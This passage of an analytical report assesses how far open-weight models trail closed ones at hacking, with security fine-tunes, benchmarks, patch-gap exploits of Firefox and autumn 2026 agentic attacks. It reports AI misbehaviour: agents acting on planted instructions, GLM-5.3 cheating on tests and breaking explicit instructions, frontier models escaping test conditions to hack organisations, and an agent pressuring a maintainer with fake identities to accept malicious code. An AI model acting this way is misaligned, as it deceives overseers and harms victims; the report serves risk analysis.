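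The exception was Feyospace-s1 on single messages, where compliance fell from 14.8% to 9.4%. The other two models' compliance rose from 8.2% to 12.0% and 10.0%. In the longer conversations, the three models complied with 86.8% to 96.4% of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 2.4% and Claude Opus 5 with 4.0%, but those models run behind their providers' filters, so the weights don't explain all of the difference.

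The team trained the model for helpfulness and hacking skill, without intending to remove its safeguards. It did no separate safety training, which it calls a necessary next step. A small team can evidently weaken a model's safeguards just by trying to make it more capable, and keeping them takes extra work that does not raise benchmark scores.

### CT0: four billion parameters and one workstation

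A month later, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) asked in *CT0* how small a security model could be and still be useful. Mayoral-Vilches, who works at the Spanish company Alias Robotics, built alias3-micro from a Qwen 3.5 checkpoint with four billion parameters. He trained it by on-policy distillation from a larger open-weight teacher, using the company's own security trajectories.

The main test was Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges that the evaluators split into 171 smaller questions. Each model got one attempt of at most five steps per question. The checkpoint answered 13 questions (7.6%) and alias3-micro answered 36 (21.1%). By the measure used above, the checkpoint accounted for about 36% of the final score. The training data excluded Cybench's challenges, so this gain is less open to doubt than Feyospace-v1's.

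The finished model took about 222 GPU-hours to train, or 314 including the variants the company tried. That is 2.5 to 3.5 days on one workstation with four GPUs, or $220 to $630 at rental prices.

The scores are poor evidence of how close the model is to the frontier, because the five-step limit hides most of what a large model can do with more time. Under that limit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 29.2%, while Alias Robotics' own 30-billion-parameter model scored 40.9%. Mayoral-Vilches notes that with three attempts and hundreds of steps, the strongest models now solve more than 80% of the whole challenges they try. The short limit does make a small model's progress visible.

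The trained model became clearly better at reviewing code and at judging whether an AI agent had behaved riskily, but on several other security tasks it did about as well as the checkpoint it was trained from, or worse.

| Task | Checkpoint | alias3-micro |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench questions | 7.6% | 21.1% |
| Reviewing Java code for vulnerabilities | 71.0% | 88.8% |
| Judging whether an AI agent behaved riskily | 69.9% | 77.4% |
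| Judging whether a reported flaw is real | 93.1% | 95.8% |
| Answering questions about a security incident | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| Interpreting malware reports | 20.3% | 20.7% |
| Recognising phishing emails | 72.0% | 60.1% |
| Extracting seven facts about a vulnerability | 47.0% | 38.0% |
| Took the action that planted instructions called for (lower is better) | 7 of 89 | 14 of 89 |

These figures are for the model when it writes out its answers. Mayoral-Vilches also added a small component that chooses between fixed options without writing anything, and the model then did much better on some of these tasks, reaching 92.5% on phishing. But for spotting attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, the same kind of component worked equally well on the checkpoint without security training, so that training made no measurable difference there.

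The last row shows a risk of using such an agent. Attackers can hide instructions in the material an agent reads, and the trained model took the action the attackers wanted twice as often as the original model did. The numbers are small, but training a model to act readily on what it reads could well have this effect.

Li and colleagues give a starker example of how uneven post-training can be. Two other models were fine-tuned from a single Qwen checkpoint that scored 19.7% on a set of CTF challenges. After fine-tuning, one scored 23.4% and the other 4.8%.

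### Which independence each project supports

Feyospace-v1 is good evidence that a few people are enough. Seven people built tens of thousands of environments, trained three models and led their size class on a widely used benchmark, partly because other developers' models wrote, screened and audited so much of the material. In *Athanor* (2026), a project unrelated to hacking, a team of AI agents ran a four-day post-training campaign, reading results and deciding what to try next. It cost about $11,800, of which the agents' inference accounted for only 9% and GPU rental for the rest. If this approach works for security training, the number of people will matter even less, but teams will depend even more on whoever supplies the agents.

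CT0 has a single author, but that is weaker evidence of how many people it takes to build such a model. CT0 depends on trajectories that the company gathered with its own agent software, and the paper describing that software has thirteen authors.

The comparison between the two projects reverses on computing power. CT0 shows that someone with one workstation can substantially improve a small model at some security tasks. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (May 2025) had already reported that a hacking agent could collect its own successes, train on them and take a final test in about seven GPU-hours. The few hundred dollars quoted for CT0 cover only the training runs, not the staff, the data or the work on the teacher. The company also had a grant from the European Innovation Council and time on a European supercomputer.

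Feyospace-v1 reports no comparable figure. The team spent $36,070 of its own money on the early phase, 93.4% of it on access to teacher models. An institution supported the later training, but the paper does not report what that cost. Lbath and colleagues spent $748 of their roughly $1,000 on teachers' trajectories. Teams that train models by imitation can spend more on teachers than on chips, at least until the models they train become large.

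Both projects relied on other developers' models. CT0 came closer to independence, because its checkpoint and teacher are both open-weight and the company can keep using them whatever their developers decide. Feyospace-v1 also used closed models, though perhaps more for convenience than from necessity. The two cheaper models, one of them open-weight, built working environments for 79% of the coding tasks they attempted, compared with 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although they had its examples to copy.

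Neither team could avoid depending on Alibaba for new base models. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, both could keep training the Qwen models they already have. But without any training from Li and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 scored higher than either older model did after their training, and a small team cannot produce a successor to Qwen 3.8.

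## How many months open-weight models trail

If a small team can rise only a little above the best checkpoint it can download, its distance from the frontier depends mostly on how far that checkpoint trails the best closed models. Researchers usually measure that distance in months. An open-weight model's lag is its release date minus the release date of the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on the same test:

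$$L(o) = d(o) - \min_{c \,:\, s(c) \ge s(o)} d(c)$$

Here *o* is the open-weight model, *c* is any closed model, *d* is a release date and *s* is a score. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the developer yaroslavvb (2026) applies this formula to an index of general ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. This 3.4-month lag does not reflect the 9-point gap between GLM-5.2 and the top closed model, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

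### AISI's estimate of July 2026

AISI used its 70 narrow tasks and its cyber ranges to measure how far open-weight models trail in hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release.

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026. On the narrow tasks it did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on 5 February, a lag of 131 days, or a little over four months. On the ranges it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, a lag of 204 days, or just under seven months.

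| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Ranges | Level with Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | about 7 months or more |

AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 but understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

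The result for narrow tasks looks fairly robust. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the February models at all four difficulty levels, and the closest closed models stayed the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task. In the US, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests, ExploitBench and a collection of CTF challenges, and also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

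AISI's claim that the gap is narrowing has less support. Its earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The new range overlaps slightly with that one and is based on two models.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. A full-length range run cost about $85 with either Opus model, nearly twice as much as with GLM-5.2. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' list prices, though it ran the open-weight models through other providers. The closed models were also older, and a newer, smaller closed model might do the same work for less.

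### Epoch's estimate of October 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later estimated a longer lag of 6 to 7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on the Cyber ECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that covers only cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the analysis to 16 October 2026.

The index combines about 15 hacking benchmarks, according to a summary of an Epoch article on the site jc-aiwiki. An index of this kind estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can put models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests. A model with few results gets a less certain score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that this applies to some of the models, and give these scores:

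| Model | First release, 2026 | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October | 171 |

Epoch and AISI measured the gap from different dates. Epoch's Mantell and Stewart put GLM-5.3 roughly where the closed frontier had been six to seven months before October, whereas AISI counted from each open-weight model's release. Epoch's figure therefore doesn't show that the gap has stopped narrowing or has widened since July.

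Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. GLM-5.3's lag was a little under five months, measured from Mythos Preview, the earliest closed model in the table that scored at least as well. If restricted models such as Mythos Preview don't count, the comparison is with GPT-5.5 and the lag was about four months. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI also estimated a lag of around four months for GLM-5.3.

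Epoch's scores are therefore consistent with AISI's range, though they don't clearly show that the gap narrowed further after July. The two ways of counting differ because a model's lag at release is fixed, while the current lag grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model is released.

Open-weight models do not seem unusually far behind in hacking. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind overall than in hacking. Its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

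A model's lag can also vary widely between tests, which a single index doesn't show. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8% it reported for Mythos 5, a later Mythos model. GLM-5.3 therefore had practically no lag on that test. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3's score was also below the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, so it was at least four months behind on that test.

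GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released two months earlier. Z.AI attributes GLM-5.3's hacking ability to expanded post-training and reinforcement learning. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3's higher score comes from a different evaluator, but the increase is large enough to suggest that a large company can shorten the lag considerably through post-training alone.

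### DeepSeek against OpenAI's restricted model

On 9 November 2026 Wired reported that an open-weight DeepSeek model had come close to matching a cyber model that OpenAI offers only to approved partners. The results came from Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Vals built two simulated networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In one, the model had to break into a corporate network through a public website. In the other, it had to compromise one company's network and use it to reach a second company's.

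OpenAI's model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, achieved about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 73%. Both figures are averages over the two tests, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The gap was wider in the two-company scenario, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek's achieved 21 (68%). If the overall figures are simple averages, DeepSeek's model must have done slightly better in the single-company scenario, with about 78% to OpenAI's 75%. That fits Mediafax's statement that DeepSeek was level or slightly ahead on some of the tests.

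The two models were about equal at breaking into one company, but OpenAI's was clearly better at the longer attack. Irregular and AISI found a similar weakness in other open-weight models. The comparison uses only two networks, so a few objectives could change the result. A model can also achieve most of the objectives without completing the attack.

The results do not give a lag in months. To calculate one, Vals would have to find out which earlier closed model first scored 73%. OpenAI's model was also no longer the company's newest when Wired's report appeared, because OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Cyber for a small group of customers on 5 November.

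The price difference was larger than the difference in scores. An attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with OpenAI's model.

### Public, private and freshly written tests

Once a test is public, its tasks and solutions can end up in training data, and developers may train on similar tasks. This can raise closed models' scores too, so it makes the lag look too short only if open-weight models gain more, perhaps because their developers have less private data and customer feedback and so rely more on public material.

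CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 provides some evidence that they do. It includes two programming tests. SWE-bench Verified is public and uses real problems from well-known open-source projects. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
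| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 scored 6 points below GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points below it on the private one. Z.AI had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Some of this contrast may arise because scores bunch together near the top of a test. Comparing odds of success roughly corrects for that. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one, so a large difference remains. But Opus 4.8's odds were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. The bias is therefore plausible but not uniform. This evidence is about programming, but both of the hacking tests that CAISI used for GLM-5.2 are public.

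Irregular found more direct evidence of memorisation when it planted flaws in open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Recalled code contributed to about 80% of the model's successes, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. A model that has memorised the original program can detect a change without analysing why it is dangerous, but this would not work on a company's private code. Closed models may also rely on memorised code, so the finding casts more doubt on GLM-5.3's score than on the size of its lag.

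Newly written tests avoid the problem, and open-weight models have sometimes done well on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test by the Israeli firm A Security, which generated new web applications with 14 flaws in each test lab. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs. The best of five closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86% per run.

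The test had 14 flaws, so the difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw. It included closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic. The results are still evidence that memorised answers don't explain all of the open-weight models' success, at least for web applications.

*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones only narrowly, a result closer to AISI's and Epoch's. The three work at Hacktron, a security company that wanted to know whether it could use open-weight models in its own product. They ran eight models in the same harness, without internet access, and counted how many of 15 real vulnerabilities each one found in Fider, a web application for collecting customer feedback. Fider's developers had fixed these vulnerabilities after the stated end of every model's training data.

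### Budgets, safeguards and release dates

The lag also depends on how much of each model's ability the evaluators draw out. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models on 291 hacking tasks and measured their time horizons with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm found a lag of 5.7 months for open models. The firm also found that GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the token limit rose from two million to ten million.

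That increase is about 1.8 doublings. Lyptus estimated that the frontier had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget equaled about ten months of progress, more than the lag between open and closed models. An evaluator who gave two models unequal budgets could therefore make the lag seem to disappear or double.

The measured gap can depend on how much time the models get, even when both get the same amount. In another of Z.AI's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit-development tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. With six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 and Mythos 5 completed 247. The extra time helped Mythos 5 more, so short tests may understate how far ahead the strongest closed models are.

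Some testing choices make open-weight models look worse than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Tests on release day also miss improvements that people make later, as the OpenAegis team did with Qwen 3.5.

Safeguards can make the lag look smaller by lowering closed models' scores, unless evaluators switch them off, as CAISI did. Pedhapati and colleagues complain of hidden guardrails that make a model perform worse on security work without openly refusing it. They found that an older version sometimes did better than a newer one. A test with safeguards on may be a good guide to what customers can get, but it will underestimate the lag in underlying ability.

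Release dates are another source of error. Laboratories usually use a model internally for some time before they announce it, so the true frontier is ahead of the public one. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, and those two weeks alone could change a four-month lag by more than a tenth. Open-weight developers also hold models back, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, but usually for less time if they are racing to catch up. If their delays are shorter, public dates make the lag look shorter than it is.

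Finally, a low hacking score may be deliberate. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. Any lag measured for that model would partly reflect Moonshot's decision to limit misuse and would overstate how far behind its engineers are.

### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

Suppose that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles every *T* months, and that open-weight models follow the same path *L* months later. The ratio between their time horizons is then

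$$\frac{h_{\text{closed}}}{h_{\text{open}}} = 2^{L/T}$$

Lyptus puts both the lag between open and closed models and the doubling time for the length of tasks they can complete at 5.7 months. The best closed models can therefore complete tasks twice as long as the best open ones can. If the lag stays constant, the difference in task length grows from 1.5 hours when closed models can complete three-hour tasks to 12 hours when they can complete 24-hour tasks.

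The ratio also grows if the frontier speeds up. AISI's estimate of the doubling time, for example, fell from eight months to 4.7 months. With a five-month lag, closed models' horizons would be about 1.5 times as long as open models' at the slower pace and 2.1 times as long at the faster one.

AISI's finding that the lag has shrunk does not necessarily mean that open-weight models are closer in ability, because the difference in ability also depends on how fast models improve. At the slower of AISI's two estimated rates, a lag of eight months, the middle of its old range, makes closed models' horizons twice as long as those of open-weight models. At the faster rate, a lag of five and a half months, the middle of its new range, makes them 2.25 times as long. This example does not show how the difference actually changed over time, because AISI's two doubling times are estimates for overlapping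 periods.

GLM-5.2 was less than seven months behind on The Last Ones, but it averaged 11 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed adds that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the difference in steps probably understates the difference in skill.

The right measure depends on the question. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with the best closed models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Someone worried about a particular kind of attack can use the lag directly to judge when a downloadable model will be able to carry it out. The gap in ability matters more for a contest between defenders using the newest closed models and attackers using open ones.

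Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April, did much better than even the faster trend predicted, as Help Net Security reports, and AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend. Epoch put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, according to jc-aiwiki. At their previous pace, open-weight models might have needed about a year to reach the same level.

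Open-weight models came close to Mythos Preview much sooner. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) announced for Anthropic in September that open-weight models now had similar abilities. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Realtid. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

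By then closed models had improved again. Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests with somewhat different scenarios, GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten and Gemini 4 Argon all twelve.

Nobody can calculate the lag for those newer results until an open-weight model matches them. Published estimates therefore cover only abilities that open-weight models have already matched. If the newest abilities, such as solving Zero Energy, prove harder to reproduce, the lag will be longer than current estimates.

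## From downloadable models to real attacks

Estimates of the lag show roughly when an ability becomes available to download, but not how many people can use it or how much damage they do. For a downloadable model to hurt anyone, the ability must exist in public weights, someone hostile must be able to run the model well enough to use it, that person or group must actually attack someone, and the attack must do harm. People often mistake evidence of one of these conditions for evidence of another. A benchmark score shows only that the ability exists. A company that has been broken into knows about the harm, but often cannot tell whether the intruder used a model, or which one.

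Proliferation is the spread of usable offensive capability to people who did not have it before. It has happened once those people can run a capable enough model, even if none of them has attacked anyone yet.

### From public weights to a working attack

Open-weight models almost certainly now have serious offensive ability. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed browser exploits about as often as Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks on another Anthropic test. That rate is low, but GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had not succeeded on any of those tasks.

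Hardware limits who can run the strongest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, say it needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips. At the same numerical precision, a 27-billion-parameter model such as Feyospace-s1 would take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on one good consumer graphics card.

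Models that fit on modest hardware are also much weaker. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), cited by Tom's Hardware, compares models on an index of general ability. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. The published lags describe the largest open-weight models, so an attacker with a single GPU is further behind the frontier than those lags suggest.

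Attackers can rent hardware instead of buying it, or pay a company that hosts the model, and AISI's cost estimates suggest that this is cheap. But a hosting company can log requests and close accounts, so its customers lose some of the secrecy that makes open weights attractive to criminals.

How much skill an attacker needs is less clear. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers gave the small GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. Kumari reports that the model combined them into an exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. But that attention came from professional security researchers, who knew which flaws to choose and could tell whether the result worked. A beginner might need much longer or fail entirely.

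Safeguards have been a minor obstacle. AISI reports that they barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model occasionally refused a task. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks Irregular gave it, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

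Most people who could run these models will never attack anyone, because they don't want to or are afraid of prison. The models' unreliability may deter some of the rest. GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, and in separate tests it repeatedly did things its instructions explicitly prohibited. An agent that violates its instructions is a risk for an intruder who wants to stay hidden, but less of a problem for a criminal who sends agents against thousands of targets and needs only a few successes.

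An attacker who gets in may still do little harm. The victim may notice the attack early, restore its systems from backups or have nothing worth stealing on the machine. We can learn little from laboratory tests about whether a break-in would lead to harm, because nobody was defending AISI's simulated networks.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a model's release adds to what attackers could already do with their own skills, existing tools and the closed models they can access. It can be close to zero even for a very capable model. If a gang already breaks into companies with stolen passwords and free scanning software, a model that does the same work equally well at the same cost adds nothing. If the model does the work at a tenth of the cost, the gang can attack more companies, which adds marginal risk even if none of the attacks are new.

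The size of the risk depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency that employs exploit writers gains mostly speed and volume. A criminal who could never have written an exploit may gain a new ability, but is less likely to have the hardware and know-how to use the model well.

How much an open-weight model adds for attackers also depends on what closed models already offer. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model turned eight of them into working exploits by itself. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. With their safeguards off, Anthropic's generally available models could build some exploits too. Few attackers can use those models without safeguards, so an open-weight model with similar skill adds more for most attackers than a comparison of scores would suggest.

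On the other hand, some criminals buy access to closed models from illegal resellers. The more common this is, the less an open-weight release adds to what criminals can do, although providers can still block requests and close the resellers' accounts. A release also adds little if an equally capable open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3, is already public, unless the new model is cheaper or easier to run.

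### Six Firefox releases

In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could attack a real product, the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, often publishes the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. During this interval, known as the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix to learn about a flaw that users' browsers still have. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. An attacker could have stolen files and saved passwords from someone who merely opened a malicious web page.

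Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest took 12 hours, and none exceeded the researchers' 48-hour limit. But Epoch's whole effort against Firefox cost over $100,000, including early trials and building a realistic offline test environment. A real attacker would have to do some of that preparation, so $1,000 is closer to the cost of repeating the attack than of carrying out the first one. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, which suggests that hosting companies do not yet watch for this kind of use very effectively.

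The six successes in six attempts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the attacks on the most recent versions all depended on a second flaw, which nobody had published. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. Epoch also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Chrome, without success. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's $20 test, in which the researchers had told the model which flaws to use. Ament and colleagues don't regard the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a more capable open-weight model might succeed.

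The marginal risk is substantial because GLM-5.3 made an existing kind of attack practical for many more people. Until recently, exploiting the patch gap took a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a restricted model. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but an attacker who can build an exploit in under two days still has several days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and then ship them faster.

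### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attacks with AI agents rose sharply in the same months. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), an account of what its staff had seen since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers had used what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks against organisations in several sectors. Security firms and researchers built these harnesses to test systems with permission, but criminals have adopted them. The most prominent is ARTEX, which attackers reportedly used to break into the European Commission's systems in October.

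A harness has to be paired with a model, so we can't tell from the name ARTEX whether an attacker used open weights. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks largely to the frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Open-weight models are therefore part of this wave of attacks, but the NCSC doesn't say how large a part, and Martin doesn't link any particular break-in to one.

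The evidence about Russia is more specific. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC has observed Russian cyber actors adapting and retraining open-source models to meet their intelligence needs, instead of developing their own from scratch. This is roughly what independent teams do, but these groups have state backing. ITPro does not report which models they used or what they achieved with them, and meeting intelligence needs could include sorting stolen documents as well as breaking into systems. The observation is good evidence that hostile groups use open-weight models, but it is not evidence of harm.

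On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been running largely automated campaigns against organisations around the world, including governments and police, since at least October. *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* (Faisal, 2026) describes agents that work from the first survey of a target through to the theft of data, retry failed requests and use any passwords they find. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bureau also published technical signs of ARTEX and 102 internet addresses connected with the campaigns.

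*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted. The article mentions no particular AI model. Earlier that week, CISA, the American agency that protects civilian government networks, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

American officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX in several recent break-ins, according to LB.ua's *ФБР попередило що хакери використовують штучний інтелект для автоматизації атак у США* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The intruders reached an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information, the FBI's national database of warrants and background checks, and systems at the Department of Agriculture. The government has not officially confirmed China's involvement, and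 confirmation would not establish that the hackers used a Chinese open-weight model.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such harnesses on 8,105 machines. Some of those services presumably belong to people testing their own systems, since the frameworks began as legitimate testing tools.

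The autumn attacks had little in common with the Firefox experiment. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agents looked for leaked or default passwords, badly configured cloud systems and weaknesses in the interfaces programs use to exchange data. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the flaws unsophisticated and well understood. He warned in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) that the attacks' speed and volume could still overwhelm organisations without good operational discipline.

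A model that is a year behind the frontier can probably find a leaked password about as well as the newest one, provided that it is cheap to run and can keep searching for a long time. The attacks show that automation is useful to ordinary attackers, but not that attackers have begun to use the advanced exploit skills that distinguish GLM-5.3 from earlier open-weight models. If those skills do spread to attackers, the effects will add to those the NCSC and the FBI have described.

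### What is known about harm

British incident figures do not show a rise in serious harm before the autumn. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The year before, it handled 429 incidents, 204 of them nationally significant, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*.

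If the agency counted both years in the same way, nationally significant incidents fell by about 60% in a year when open-weight models became much better at hacking. A change in how it classifies incidents could explain a drop that large. The period also ended just as GLM-5.3 came out and before the increase the NCSC has seen since September, so the figures don't measure the effects of either. Still, they are a reason not to assume that damage rises in step with benchmark scores.

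### Open and closed models in defence

In July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off OpenAI's models, which is the clearest case of open-weight models helping to defend a company. A model that a company runs itself is especially useful during an intrusion, because staff have to study the attacker's code and search logs that may contain customers' data. It is impossible to tell from one incident how much the models contributed compared with the company's own engineers.

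The case also complicates the usual view that open weights help attackers and closed models protect victims. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test conditions, reached the internet and hacked several organisations by themselves, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026). No criminal had to obtain those models or decide to attack, so keeping the weights private offered no protection against this kind of accident.

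AISI disclosed an incident of its own soon afterwards. Pinsent Masons reports that an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer caught the code in ordinary review and refused it, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

Defenders have achieved far more by finding flaws before attackers do, mostly with closed models. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. At Mozilla, the model helped find and fix 271 bugs in a single Firefox release, 180 of them rated high in severity, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from a typical 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

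Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that, besides finding bugs, its engineers had to connect the model to their whole process for handling security bugs, including deciding where it should look and removing reports of known flaws. Mozilla has the staff to do this, but a volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings may receive as many reports and be unable to handle them.

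Open-weight models could extend this work to organisations that closed developers have not chosen as partners. The security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for cybersecurity work close to frontier quality, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organisations use agents to find and patch flaws in the software they run, including products they bought, without waiting for the vendor. This would fix flaws sooner, but organisations would have to make sure that their own patches didn't break anything.

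### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have a lasting advantage over attackers. Once a developer fixes a flaw and users install the fix, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw against them. Developers can also run a model over their code before anyone else sees it. If models eventually find nearly all the exploitable flaws in a program, a developer who looks first can leave very few for attackers to find.

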